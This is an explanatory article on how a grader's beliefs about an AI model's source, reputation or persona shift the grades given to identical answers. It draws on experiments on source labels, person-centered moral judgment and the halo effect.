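# How a model's perceived character affects the grades people give its answers

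## What does it mean for a grade to depend on who gave the answer?

People who grade answers from artificial intelligence (AI) systems often know, or think they know, what produced each answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to measure how much that belief changes the grade when the text stays the same. Companies use such grades to train, rank and check their models, so a prejudice about the source can end up in the model.

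*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) showed 1,502 American adults two short exchanges and had them rate the credibility of the advice from 1 to 5. In one, a patient who wanted to lower their cholesterol asked whether to keep eating eggs. The other was about chest discomfort. Some participants read that the replies came from Nurse Dobson, a licensed nurse answering through a patient portal. Others read that they came from ChatGPT, and the rest that they came from an "AI nurse", a system trained on medical data. Averaged over the two exchanges, the advice scored 3.53 as the nurse's, 3.21 as ChatGPT's and 3.13 as the AI nurse's. The gap between the nurse and ChatGPT is about as large as the gap between advice that fits common sense and accurate advice that does not (3.46 against 3.12).

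A source label is a statement to the grader, such as "this reply came from ChatGPT," about who or what produced an answer. The statement may be true or false. The label effect is the change the label makes to the grade when the answer stays the same.

### Who grades AI answers

Developers use much of the grading directly in training. They pay people to read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. They then use these choices, known as preference data, to train the model towards the kind of answer people picked.

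Public leaderboards use the same sort of comparison. LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. It tells users that their votes have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards its official rankings. This is called blind grading, because the grader isn't told which model gave which answer.

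Safety reviewers read a model's answers, or the code and plans it produces, and report whatever is dangerous, dishonest or wrong. A reviewer who works for the company that built the model usually knows which model is being tested and may have firm views about it.

The grader is increasingly a language model. Microsoft, for example, uses OpenAI's models to judge the relevance of results in its search engine Bing (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*). Using an AI grader does not obviously remove the problem, since Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that source labels bias the trust judgments of AI graders as well as those of people.

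### The persona and how it reaches the grader

A persona here is the character that a grader attributes to a system: its supposed motives, honesty, warmth and ability. This character may have little to do with the model. Landrum and colleagues measured something close to this by asking participants who had read the exchanges to rate the source's competence and benevolence on seven-point scales. The human nurse averaged 5.6 for competence and 5.39 for benevolence, while ChatGPT averaged 4.88 and 4.81. People therefore attributed different characters to two sources of the same advice, but they rated the sources after grading the advice, so the ratings cannot show that the persona caused the grades.

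A model's name is often enough to suggest a persona. OpenAI and Google label the tiers of their models with words such as "pro", "mini" and "flash". *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) gives this example and compares the possible effect to a placebo. A patient can improve on an inert pill because they believe in it, and a user who picks the weaker-sounding tier may be less satisfied even if the same model is behind both names. Descriptions on a product page give more detail. Users learn about a model's reputation even earlier, through news stories, leaderboards and colleagues. The interface also matters, since some of the trust users have in a hospital extends to a reply in its patient portal.

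When a system apologises, hedges or sounds warm, its tone gives the grader evidence about its character, but the tone is also part of the answer. An experimenter who changes the tone cannot claim that both groups read the same text.

Studies in this area vary four different beliefs, and much confusion comes from treating them as one:

- Motives: whether the system wants to help, to sell something or to manipulate. This is the belief closest to moral character, and few experiments have varied it while holding the answer fixed.
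- Ability: whether the system is a leading model or an old and weak one.
- Maker: which company or country built it, and with what politics. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a warning before they talked to an AI that its training data might lean to the left or to the right.
- Kind: whether the source is an AI at all or a human being.

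One label can carry several of these beliefs. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment on literary passages. The original labels included "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" for the machine's text and the name of the writer Queneau for the human text. A reader who prefers the human text may be responding to human authorship, to a famous name or to an opinion of GPT-4, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

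Psychology has two established ideas about why a persona would affect a grade. Person-centered moral judgment is the theory that people who seem to be judging an act are often judging the character of whoever did it. The halo effect occurs when a grader's overall impression of someone influences their ratings of qualities they should judge separately, as when a likeable speaker also seems well informed.

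### Why the answer has to stay the same

In a fixed-answer experiment, every group grades the same text under a different source label. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, ran two such experiments with 2,280 participants in total. They prepared four short medical dialogues on subjects such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a physician edited and checked them. One group read that a physician had written the replies, another that an AI had, and a third, correctly, that the two had worked together. Because the text was identical, any reliable difference between the groups' ratings must come from the label.

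A same-system experiment holds the AI constant and changes its description. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks, each with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. A landing page introduced the model by name, with scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page described a stronger model than the one that replied, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. For another third, it described a weaker one. People who read the description of a stronger model rated their model as more useful and more intelligent before using it, and part of the gap remained afterwards.

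The participants had not read the same text, so this may not be a label effect. In a task that asked for funny acronyms, people with an undersold model sent fewer, longer messages than people with an oversold one, and more often treated the model as a collaborator. Different messages draw different replies, so a group that ends up with a better opinion of the model may have had a better conversation.

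Morabito and colleagues partly answer this worry. An AI grader scored participants' final submissions and found no significant difference in quality between the descriptions, which makes expectation the likelier explanation. But the grader scored only the finished products, while participants rated the whole session, including the model's replies along the way. Same-system experiments are closer to ordinary use, since people talk to the model, and they are the right way to study how a description affects users. Only a fixed-answer experiment can test whether identical answers get different grades.

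### Why a blind group is needed

Suppose that the same advice scores 3.53 under a nurse's name and 3.21 under ChatGPT's. To tell whether the nurse's name raised the grade or ChatGPT's lowered it, researchers need a third group that grades the text with no label. If that group averaged 3.5, nearly all of the gap would be a penalty for the AI, whereas an average of 3.2 would make it a bonus for the nurse. Neither Landrum and colleagues nor Reis and colleagues had an unlabelled group, so their results show a difference between labels but not whether it comes from a penalty or a bonus.

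Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked participants to rate relationship advice under a human label, an AI label or no label. People wrote half of the advice, and the language model GPT-4 wrote the other half. On a five-point scale of overall quality, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.13 under the human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 under the AI label. At face value, the AI label lowered GPT-4's average rating by 0.17 points, while the human label raised it by only 0.05.

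That reading calls for caution because the label's overall effect on quality ratings did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance (p = .038; they required p < .01). They also dropped 288 people who misremembered what the instructions had said about authorship, and only 155 of the remaining 641 were in the unlabelled group. The researchers had also chosen texts that earlier readers thought sounded human, so participants without a label may have assumed a human author, which would bring their grades close to those given under the human label.

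This last difficulty is general, because people who are given no label guess one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which thousands of people guessed whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI. Respondents called their own favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues also revisited an experiment on poetry. Among readers who were not told who wrote the poems, the gap in ratings between poems they thought were human and poems they thought were AI was about as large as the gap that explicit labels produced in other groups. Readers may enjoy a poem because it seems human, or decide that it must be human because they enjoyed it. In either case, people in a blind group still guess who made the work, so their grades do not show how people would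 grade without any belief about authorship.

### How large is the difference?

Some studies grade from 1 to 5 and others from 1 to 7, so raw gaps are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread of the individual grades:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / pooled standard deviation

In Festor and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4's advice scored 4.13 under the human label and 3.91 under the AI label, a difference of 0.22. The standard deviation within each group was about 0.95, so the standardized difference, d, is 0.22 / 0.95, or roughly 0.23. For human-written advice, the same calculation gives only 0.10. The content mattered more than the label, since across all labels readers preferred GPT-4's advice to the human advice by d = 0.41.

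By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In their first study, Reis and colleagues found that people graded advice higher for empathy (d = 0.27) and reliability (d = 0.28) when it was labeled as coming from a physician rather than an AI. They found no effect on how easy the advice was to understand. If grades follow a bell curve, a d of 0.28 means that a grade picked at random from the physician group will exceed one picked from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

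### A simple model of the grade

It helps to have a rough picture of how a belief about the source could enter a grade. Suppose that the grader mixes what the answer deserves with what they expected from its source:

grade = (1 − w) × quality + w × expectation

Here w is the expectation weight, the share of the grade that comes from what the grader expected of the source rather than from the answer. The label has no effect on the grade at w = 0, and at w = 1 the grade depends entirely on the grader's expectations.

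Suppose an answer has a quality of 60 out of 100, and graders give their expectation a weight w of 0.3. A grader who believes a strong model wrote the answer expects 80, and gives it 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66. A grader who believes a weak model wrote it expects 40, and gives it 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54. The label effect is 12 points, which is w times the difference between the two expectations. Averaging the grades of many graders who share an expectation does not remove their shared error.

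The formula also shows what a blind group contributes. If graders who see no label expect 60, they give 60, and the two labels shift the grade by equal amounts in opposite directions. If they expect 40, they give 54, and the whole 12-point gap looks like a bonus for the strong model.

The formula is illustrative, though there is some support for its general shape. Nobody has measured a universal w, and the quality of an answer is rarely a known number. In two experiments with 1,260 participants, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, found that higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equivalent quality, and that judgments were more distorted when expectation and performance were further apart. The formula has both features, since the error in a grade is w × (expectation − quality). It leaves out disappointment. A grader who expected a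 brilliant answer may mark a mediocre one down for falling short, and no positive value of w will produce that.

A positive w is sometimes reasonable. For example, a patient who cannot check medical advice has good reason to consider who gave it. But it is a mistake for someone else to treat the resulting grade as a measurement of the answer alone.

Safety reviewers often report a flaw or let the answer pass, without giving a score. A model's persona could change their sensitivity, which is how well they tell flawed answers from sound ones, or their criterion, which is how much evidence of a flaw they require before reporting one. For example, a reviewer might report 80% of flawed answers and wrongly report 20% of sound ones. If the reviewer trusts the model and so requires more evidence, with no loss of sensitivity, those rates might fall to 63% and 9%. The reviewer would look more careful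 because they raise fewer false alarms, but they would miss 37% of flawed answers instead of 20%.

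## Why do people judge an act by the character of whoever did it?

In much of moral philosophy, the verdict on an act should not depend on what the observer thinks of the person who did it. Consequentialists judge the act by its results, and deontologists judge it by whether it broke a rule. Psychologists long focused on acts too, asking how people come to see them as right or wrong.

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) argue in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people judging an act most want to know whom they can trust, because they have to live and work with others. On their account, people treat an act as a signal of lasting traits such as integrity and empathy. The more an act reveals about those traits, the more it counts in the judgment, and an act that does little harm can reveal a lot.

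Bad acts usually reveal more about character than good ones, because people often have ulterior motives for being generous. Rare or extreme behavior also reveals more than common behavior. Uhlmann and colleagues describe a hiring experiment in which one candidate for an executive post asked for a $40,000 marble table as part of the pay. Participants preferred to pay a different candidate $1 million more in salary, because they took the request as a sign of poor integrity and expected the first candidate to put selfish interests before the company's.

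### When act and person come apart

People sometimes think worse of the person who did the less immoral act, so they aren't judging character simply by adding up the wrongness of what each person did. Uhlmann and colleagues call this pattern an act-person dissociation and describe several experiments that show it. Participants thought it was worse to physically attack a coworker, such as by punching them, than to mutter a racial slur about the coworker that nobody heard. But they thought the man who muttered the slur had the worse character, and they were less willing to be friends with him. In a similar experiment, participants judged beating up a girlfriend to be more immoral than beating up her cat, but they saw the man who attacked the cat as more coldhearted.

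People can approve of an act and still think less of the person for doing it. In one study, participants read about a hospital administrator who bought equipment that would save many future patients, which left no money for one little boy's operation. They praised the decision but thought less of his character because he seemed to lack empathy. They still rated him a better leader than an administrator who paid for the operation.

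These results show that people can hold one opinion of an act and another of whoever did it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to grade an answer from a source they distrust. However, the results mostly concern how people infer someone's character from what he did, whereas a biased grader judges an answer by their opinion of its source.

Uhlmann and colleagues say that this reverse path "can also hold". They cite an experiment in which participants judged someone who had defaced a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. Those who first thought about the person's character judged the act more harshly. Attention to character can therefore affect how people judge an act. But all the participants judged the same person, so the experiment doesn't show whether an act looks worse when a worse person does it. To test that, researchers have to vary the person and keep the act the same.

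### The same act by a different person

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Alicke (1992, *Culpable Causation*) had 174 psychology students read about John, who was driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hit another car at an intersection and injured its driver. John was hurrying home to hide something from his parents. Half of the students read that it was an anniversary present, and the other half read that it was a vial of cocaine. The story also gave a second cause for the crash, which was either oil on the road, a branch that covered the stop sign, or another driver who ran a stop sign.

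Alicke asked the students to complete the sentence "The primary cause of this accident was". Of the 87 students who had read about the cocaine, 69 named John's behavior, compared with 43 of the 87 who had read about the present. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students who had read about the cocaine also rated John as more of a cause (6.50 against 5.70) and as more responsible (6.98 against 6.10). Alicke reported no matching effect on how much money students would award the injured driver.

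The cocaine had no effect on how fast John was going or how well his brakes worked. But Alicke varied John's reason for a single trip, and students had to guess the rest of his character from it, so the experiment is more like telling graders why a system gave an answer than telling them about its record.

Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, had participants learn about people's character by watching a series of their choices. Participants believed earlier volunteers had made the choices, but a computer model had generated them. Each option paired an amount of money for the decider with a number of painful electric shocks for a stranger, and the option with more money also had more shocks. The "good" deciders required £2.43 for each extra shock, while the "bad" ones required only £0.40. After each choice, participants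 rated it from blameworthy to praiseworthy.

When a good and a bad decider faced the same options, they made the same choice about two-thirds of the time. The trials where their choices matched resemble a fixed-answer experiment, because the act is identical and only the reputation differs. Siegel and colleagues ran the task twice, with 40 people each time. Participants judged the bad decider slightly more harshly for identical choices, but the difference was statistically significant only in the second study (p = 0.076 in the first, p = 0.021 in the second), so the direct evidence for a penalty is rather weak.

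A second, firmer result was that consequences affected people's judgments more when the decider was bad. Each additional shock added more blame for a bad decider's harmful choice than for a good decider's, and each shock spared added more praise for a bad decider's helpful choice. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people pay closer attention to everything a threatening person does.

The steeper response to bad deciders does not fit the simplest version of the formula in the previous section, in which a persona that changed only the grader's expectation would shift every grade by the same amount. The formula would also need a smaller expectation weight w to explain it, as if participants who distrusted the decider examined the choice itself more closely. If graders of AI answers behave the same way, a bad reputation could lower a model's grades overall and also widen the gap between its good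 and poor answers.

### Good deeds by bad people

The deciders in Siegel and colleagues' study earned their reputations through the same kind of choice that participants then judged. In *Moral contamination*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) asked whether a person's history in one part of life affects judgments of an unrelated act. The 68 participants in their first study read about Leonard, who runs into a burning building to rescue a child's kitten. Some read nothing else about him, some also read that he worked for an organization that helped homeless people, and some also read that he had raped and assaulted seven women.

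On a seven-point scale, participants rated the rescue at 6.22 when they knew nothing about Leonard, 6.46 when he helped the homeless and 5.44 when he was a rapist. The good history raised the rating only slightly, while the terrible one lowered it by almost a point. A second sample of 247 people also gave the rapist less credit than the unknown man, but the difference was smaller (4.72 against 5.18).

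Suspicion of a hidden motive doesn't seem to fully explain why people gave the rapist less credit for the rescue. Protzko and Schooler tried to rule this out by writing that Leonard acted "without thinking and completely on impulse", and in their next study they asked 314 people whether he had another motive. Most said no, including 84% of those who read about the rapist. Among those who said no, the rescue still earned less credit when the rapist did it (d = 0.27).

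Participants may also have rated Leonard's deed lower because they wanted to condemn him and had no other way to do it. Psychologists call this response substitution. Protzko and Schooler give an example close to product grading, in which people rate candy as lower in quality if they believe its maker also markets cigarettes to children, but not if they can also say that the company is immoral. In a study of 162 people, offering space for comments did not noticeably shrink the penalty for Leonard's rescue. The data favored "no difference" by only about two to one, so response substitution remains possible. It would be easy to test with graders of AI answers.

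Later studies used milder histories. With 1,512 participants, Protzko and Schooler found that the worse a man's past, the less credit people gave him for dropping a penny in a homeless man's cup, holding a door for an elderly woman or chasing a purse snatcher. Talking in a theater was too minor an offense to lower the credit he got. His past made no reliable difference when he pulled a child out of the way of a speeding car, but every group rated that act near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to show.

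In the last study, 1,500 people rated someone's pursuit of a purse snatcher. The average rating was 6.08 when participants learned that the pursuer had divorced a spouse who lost their job, and 6.28 when they learned only that the pursuer had brown hair, a small standardized difference of 0.19. The difference was no smaller when participants read that a computer had picked the fact at random, so they probably weren't using the fact just because the researchers seemed to think it mattered.

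The results were different for bad deeds. Protzko and Schooler had 206 people read about a child who ran into a man named Leonard and broke an arm. Leonard had either shoved the child in anger or not seen the child coming. Depending on the version, he was a rapist, a volunteer at a homeless shelter or a man with no described past. His history changed what people thought of him and how likely they thought he was to shove a child in future, but it had no detectable effect on how immoral they found the act or how much they blamed him for it.

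If this asymmetry held for AI systems, people would give a model with a bad reputation less credit for good answers, but they would not excuse bad answers from a model with a good reputation. That would ease the worry that reviewers go easy on a model they like.

This evidence is too weak to rely on, however. Protzko and Schooler divided 206 people among six versions of the story and acknowledge that they cannot rule out a small effect. Nearly everyone also condemned the deliberate shove and excused the accident, so ratings were already close to the ends of the scale and character could do little to change them. Flaws in AI answers are seldom as obvious as a child's broken arm. Siegel and colleagues asked participants to judge a mixture of harmful and helpful choices, and did find signs that people judged bad deciders more harshly.

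### When character moves and the act does not

A persona can bias a grade in this way only if the grader forms an opinion of the source and that opinion affects how they judge what it did. People form such opinions very easily. Bocian, Myslinska Szarek and colleagues (2022), in *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments*, studied what happens when people like someone for reasons unrelated to morality. In the first of three studies, 653 Polish participants made faces at a woman on what they thought was a live video call. She was a recorded actress who either copied their expressions or kept her face still. Participants then read an assessment from her work supervisor that either left out moral behavior, praised her for always admitting when she was late, or reported that she had altered a job sheet to hide her lateness.

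Participants who read the assessment that left out morality rated her moral character at 5.04 out of 7 if she had copied their expressions and at 3.98 if she had not. The information about her conduct had a larger effect. Averaged over both kinds of call, the honest employee scored 5.47 and the dishonest one 3.05.

Bocian and colleagues conclude that facts about past behavior limit the effect of liking, but their averages only partly support this. People who read that the woman had altered the job sheet still rated her character 1.06 points higher when she copied their expressions, the same difference as among people who had no moral information about her. The difference was smaller, 0.59 points, among those who read that she was honest. Knowing someone's record can therefore outweigh a pleasant manner without removing its influence. Participants rated the woman's character, though, not anything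 she had done.

The second step is less dependable. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (Laurent and Li, 2024), 275 people read about John, who snacked in front of the television on either chips or dead skin from his feet, and then either shoplifted or masturbated in a convenience store restroom. Participants thought the John who ate skin had a more immoral character (4.59 against 3.72 out of 7, d = 0.51), but they did not rate his act as significantly more immoral (p = 0.199) or want him punished more.

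A second experiment, with 238 students, compared disgusting habits with merely odd ones and found the same result. The students thought worse of the disgusting man's character than of the odd man's, whether he urinated on a school fence or bought dinner for a penniless stranger, but their moral ratings of each act did not differ significantly between the two men. Samples of this size could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Protzko and Schooler's last study, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

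A correlation between what people think of a model and how they grade its answers would be weak evidence that the first causes the second. In Laurent and Li's first experiment, people who thought worse of John's character also tended to think worse of his act, with a correlation above 0.6. Yet when the researchers made John's character look worse, the average rating of the act hardly changed. Additional analyses suggested that two opposing influences had cancelled out, but Laurent and Li had not planned these analyses in advance.

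### Are blamers biased or drawing reasonable inferences?

When character does affect how people judge an act, psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake. Alicke thought that his students wanted to blame John and adjusted their view of the accident to justify it. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, he called this the stain criterion, meaning that people name as the main cause whichever act leaves the worst stain on somebody. Alicke (2000) later called such biases "central rather than peripheral" to the psychology of blame.

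Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, thinks the effect is more likely "informational, not motivational". A man who rushes home to hide cocaine may well be more reckless or impulsive than one who rushes home to hide a present, and a reckless driver is more likely to have done something avoidable at the intersection. Someone with no wish to condemn John could therefore still give him a higher causal rating when he was hiding cocaine. Guglielmo compares this with Rule 404(b), an American rule of evidence that forbids lawyers from using a defendant's past wrongs to argue directly for guilt but lets them use those wrongs to show things like motive, intent or knowledge.

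Observers judge an act partly by what they infer was in the person's mind. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, give the example of a man who interrupts a woman. An onlooker may blame him for not respecting women, then learn that he is deaf in one ear and did not realize she was speaking. The blame fades, even though the interruption is the same, because the onlooker has revised their view of what he was thinking. Similarly, an AI answer could leave out a drug's side effect by mistake or to help sell the drug, and a grader who knows something about the system will use that knowledge to decide which explanation is right.

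Guglielmo also reviews four studies in which a man kills an intruder, who turns out to be either a dangerous criminal or his daughter's boyfriend. If people simply wanted to blame someone for the worse outcome, that outcome should raise blame even among people who think the man was equally negligent. It did so in only one study, and the correlation averaged 0.17 across the four. The path through negligence was significant in all four and averaged 0.42. People who blamed the man more also tended to think he had been more careless.

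Guglielmo takes this as evidence against Alicke, but the statistics would look the same if people had already decided to blame the man and exaggerated his carelessness to justify the decision.

A better test would give participants no need to infer the motive from character. Protzko and Schooler came close by describing the rescue as impulsive and then looking only at participants who agreed that Leonard had no other motive. These participants still gave the rapist less credit, which is hard to explain as an inference about why he went in. An experiment described by Uhlmann and colleagues also suggests that people are not only drawing sensible inferences. Participants read about a customer who left a restaurant without paying. They later remembered the bill as larger if he had done it on purpose than if he had forgotten, although his intentions are not evidence of what the meal cost.

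Both processes may well be at work. In Alam and Gill's model, a person can blame a wrongdoer immediately, perhaps because of an earlier impression of them, and then may or may not reconsider. Protzko and Schooler's last study gives this some support. A bad history had less effect on people who said they enjoyed thinking hard, though the result only just reached significance.

Uhlmann and colleagues defend the use of character more broadly. They argue that it is an irrational bias only when the information is irrelevant to the case, and that it can be sensible when people do not know exactly what happened. That is a reasonable standard, and how it applies depends on the grading task. A reviewer who finds an unexplained line in a model's code has some reason to be more suspicious if the model has hidden things before, but that history is no reason to mark a correct sum wrong. Character should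 matter less the more of the answer a grader can check, and when the grader can check all of it, a label effect is hard to defend as an inference.

### Do people think an AI can do wrong?

All of these experiments were about human beings. The person-centered account can apply to AI systems only if people see them as capable of doing right or wrong, a capacity psychologists call moral agency.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, measured how much moral agency people attribute to different things. Each of 975 American adults saw short descriptions and pictures of 13 entities, drawn at random from a list of 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, a corporation and an adult human. Participants rated how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers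 averaged the two ratings to give each entity a moral agency score from 0 to 100.

An adult human scored 94.28 and a plate 9.33. The 14 AI systems ranged from 23.20 for the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to 54.58 for a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, which scored about the same as a chimpanzee. ChatGPT scored about the same as a cat. Replika, a companion chatbot, and Wysa, a mental health chatbot, both scored significantly higher than ChatGPT. All the AI systems scored well below a corporation.

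People therefore attribute some moral agency to AI, but much less than they attribute to one another. The amount also varies from system to system, so a persona could matter. Ladak and colleagues found that people attributed more moral agency to systems that seemed better able to plan or feel. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock, but people in Landrum and colleagues' experiment on medical advice still credited it with some benevolence. So people may still find some character to judge in ChatGPT, even if empathy is a core part of moral character, as Uhlmann and colleagues say.

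Ladak and colleagues also mention an experiment in which participants read that a human, a corporation or a robot had chosen to use a fertilizer that polluted the groundwater. They blamed the robot to some extent, but less than they blamed the human or the corporation for the same choice. The actor therefore affected the judgment of the act. However, the experiment varied the kind of actor and did not compare a well-meaning robot with a malicious one.

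Research on person-centered moral judgment looks at how people judge other people, so applying it to people who grade AI answers is an inference. A direct test would keep the answers the same and vary only the AI's moral history. Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot described as caring or manipulative come closer to this, because they vary its supposed motives. Even a clear effect on blame wouldn't establish an effect on grades, because most graders rate whether an answer is accurate or useful, and few rate whether giving it was right. A model's moral reputation would change those grades only if it also affected judgments that aren't moral, as the halo effect predicts.

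## How does one impression spread across separate ratings?

The halo effect is the spread of one overall impression into separate ratings. Through it, a model's reputation for honesty could raise its grades for accuracy or clarity. The concept of the halo effect comes from research on how people rate one another.

### Thorndike's aviation cadets

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated their men. The officers had to rate qualities such as intelligence, physique, leadership and character separately. The handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives Thorndike's results for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect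 one.

It is hard to believe that intelligence and physique go together so closely, though a clever cadet may well make a better leader. CiteOriginal's *Quoted Definition* quotes Thorndike's conclusion that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". They thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior, and this feeling influenced their rating of each quality.

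### Why a correlation is not enough

The statistical sign of a halo is that ratings correlate more strongly than the qualities themselves do. A formula like the one for the expectation weight shows why:

rating = (1 − h) × quality + h × overall impression

Here h is the share of each rating that comes from the overall impression. Suppose that two qualities have nothing to do with each other or with the impression, and that all three vary equally from one answer to the next. The two ratings will still correlate, because the same impression enters both:

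correlation = h² / ((1 − h)² + h²)

If h is 0.4, the correlation is 0.16 / 0.52, or about 0.31. If h is 0.5, it rises to 0.5.

Ratings alone can't show whether a halo effect caused the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.31 would also appear if graders had no halo effect and the two qualities really did correlate at 0.31. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) make this point about looks and personality in *The Halo Effect*. People with pleasant personalities may be better looking on average, in which case accurate ratings of the two would also be correlated.

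Differences in taste can also make separate ratings correlate. Suppose one grader likes blunt answers with plain formatting, and another likes warm answers with elaborate formatting. If blunt models also tend to format plainly, each grader will give high marks for layout to the answers they also mark highly for tone. The two marks will correlate even though neither affected the other.

One solution is to measure the qualities independently. *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* describes a study in which 14 experts carefully rated recorded job performances. The researchers treated the experts' average ratings as "true scores" and compared them with ratings from 146 students who watched the same tapes. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of selection interviews, mentions that raters expected university students with attractive faces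 to do better academically, but attractiveness did not correlate with their actual performance. Developers can check the accuracy of many AI answers in a similar way, but it's much harder to find a true score for warmth or trustworthiness.

The other solution is an experiment that changes the overall impression and leaves the quality alone.

### The warm and the cold lecturer

People fill gaps in their knowledge with guesses. If we like someone and don't know whether they are honest, we may assume they are. Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know whether a halo could also change how people judge things they can see and hear for themselves.

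At the University of Michigan, 118 students watched a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a strong French accent. He answered the same questions about his teaching in one of two ways. In the warm version, he said he encouraged class discussion and found it stimulating. In the cold version, he said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Students rated how much they liked him on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one.

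The students then rated his physical appearance, his mannerisms and his accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. The same was true of his mannerisms. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

An actor playing a cold man may frown more, so his appearance might have differed between the two recordings. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson played the recordings without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This is fairly good evidence that the difference came from what he said. With only 34 students, though, a modest difference in his expression could have gone unnoticed, and a test without sound can't rule out that he spoke with a thicker accent in the cold version.

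The students did not notice the influence. When asked whether their liking for the lecturer had affected their other ratings, most said it had not, and most stuck to their denials in interviews afterwards. The researchers asked another group whether the lecturer's looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said these had made them like him less. They may have been partly right, since his accent could have been unattractive to begin with, but they had the main direction of influence backwards. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that institutions should not rely on reviewers' assurances that they can judge independently, even when the reviewers are honest. The same caution applies when a safety reviewer sincerely reports that a model's reputation made no difference.

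Later work supports the general pattern, though not always with an equally demanding test. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, a 1988 experiment, students were more likely to see a lecturer as an effective teacher if they had been led to believe he was warm. They also thought him more humorous and less irritable. Whether they were told he was a professor of physical education or of social psychology made no difference. The description of him as warm is more like a source label than the Belgian's performance is, because the researchers supplied it as information about him. Some of the ratings, such as how sociable he seemed, nearly restate warmth, so the rating of his teaching is better evidence that one impression spread to other judgments.

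The best-known halo effect today comes from good looks. *What is beautiful is still good* summarizes decades of research in which people judged attractive individuals to be more intelligent, more trustworthy and better qualified for jobs. It also notes that most of these studies were small and used few faces with little diversity, so it is unclear how far their results generalize.

An older experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer to grading answers. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had, and the gap was especially large when the essay was poor. The students could read the whole essay, so they didn't need to guess its quality from a photograph. If people grade AI answers the same way, a good persona would help weak answers most, and those are the answers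 a reviewer most needs to catch.

### What happens when nobody knows the model's name

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, runs HUMAINE, a project that asks members of the public to compare AI models on several qualities at once. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two models side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". After at least three turns, participants picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities: task performance; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety. They also chose an overall winner.

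A later report, Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, covers data up to June 2026. It analyzes these ratings with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could account for many ratings. A single factor explained 65% of the variance across the five ratings, compared with about 20% if they had been unrelated.

Prolific calls this a halo effect. It interprets the four separate ratings as largely repeating one general sense of which model the participant preferred. As further support, Prolific notes that its best attempts to predict the winner from the conversation were right about 66% of the time, close to the 65% share of variance. This comparison is not very persuasive, because a share of variance and a rate of correct guesses are different quantities, and a coin toss would already guess half of the winners.

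The overall rating should also correlate with the other four even without a halo effect, because participants were supposed to consider every aspect of the conversation when they chose the overall winner.

Separate ratings may instead rise together because good answers are good in several ways. A model that understands a question well will probably answer it more accurately, explain the answer more clearly and adapt better to the next question. Prolific found that when participants clearly preferred one model, the measured difference in quality between the two was more than twice as large as in close contests, so participants were responding to real differences in quality. However, language models supplied some of those quality scores, and Li and Chaturvedi (2026) found in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* that AI graders also let other qualities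 affect their score for the one they are judging.

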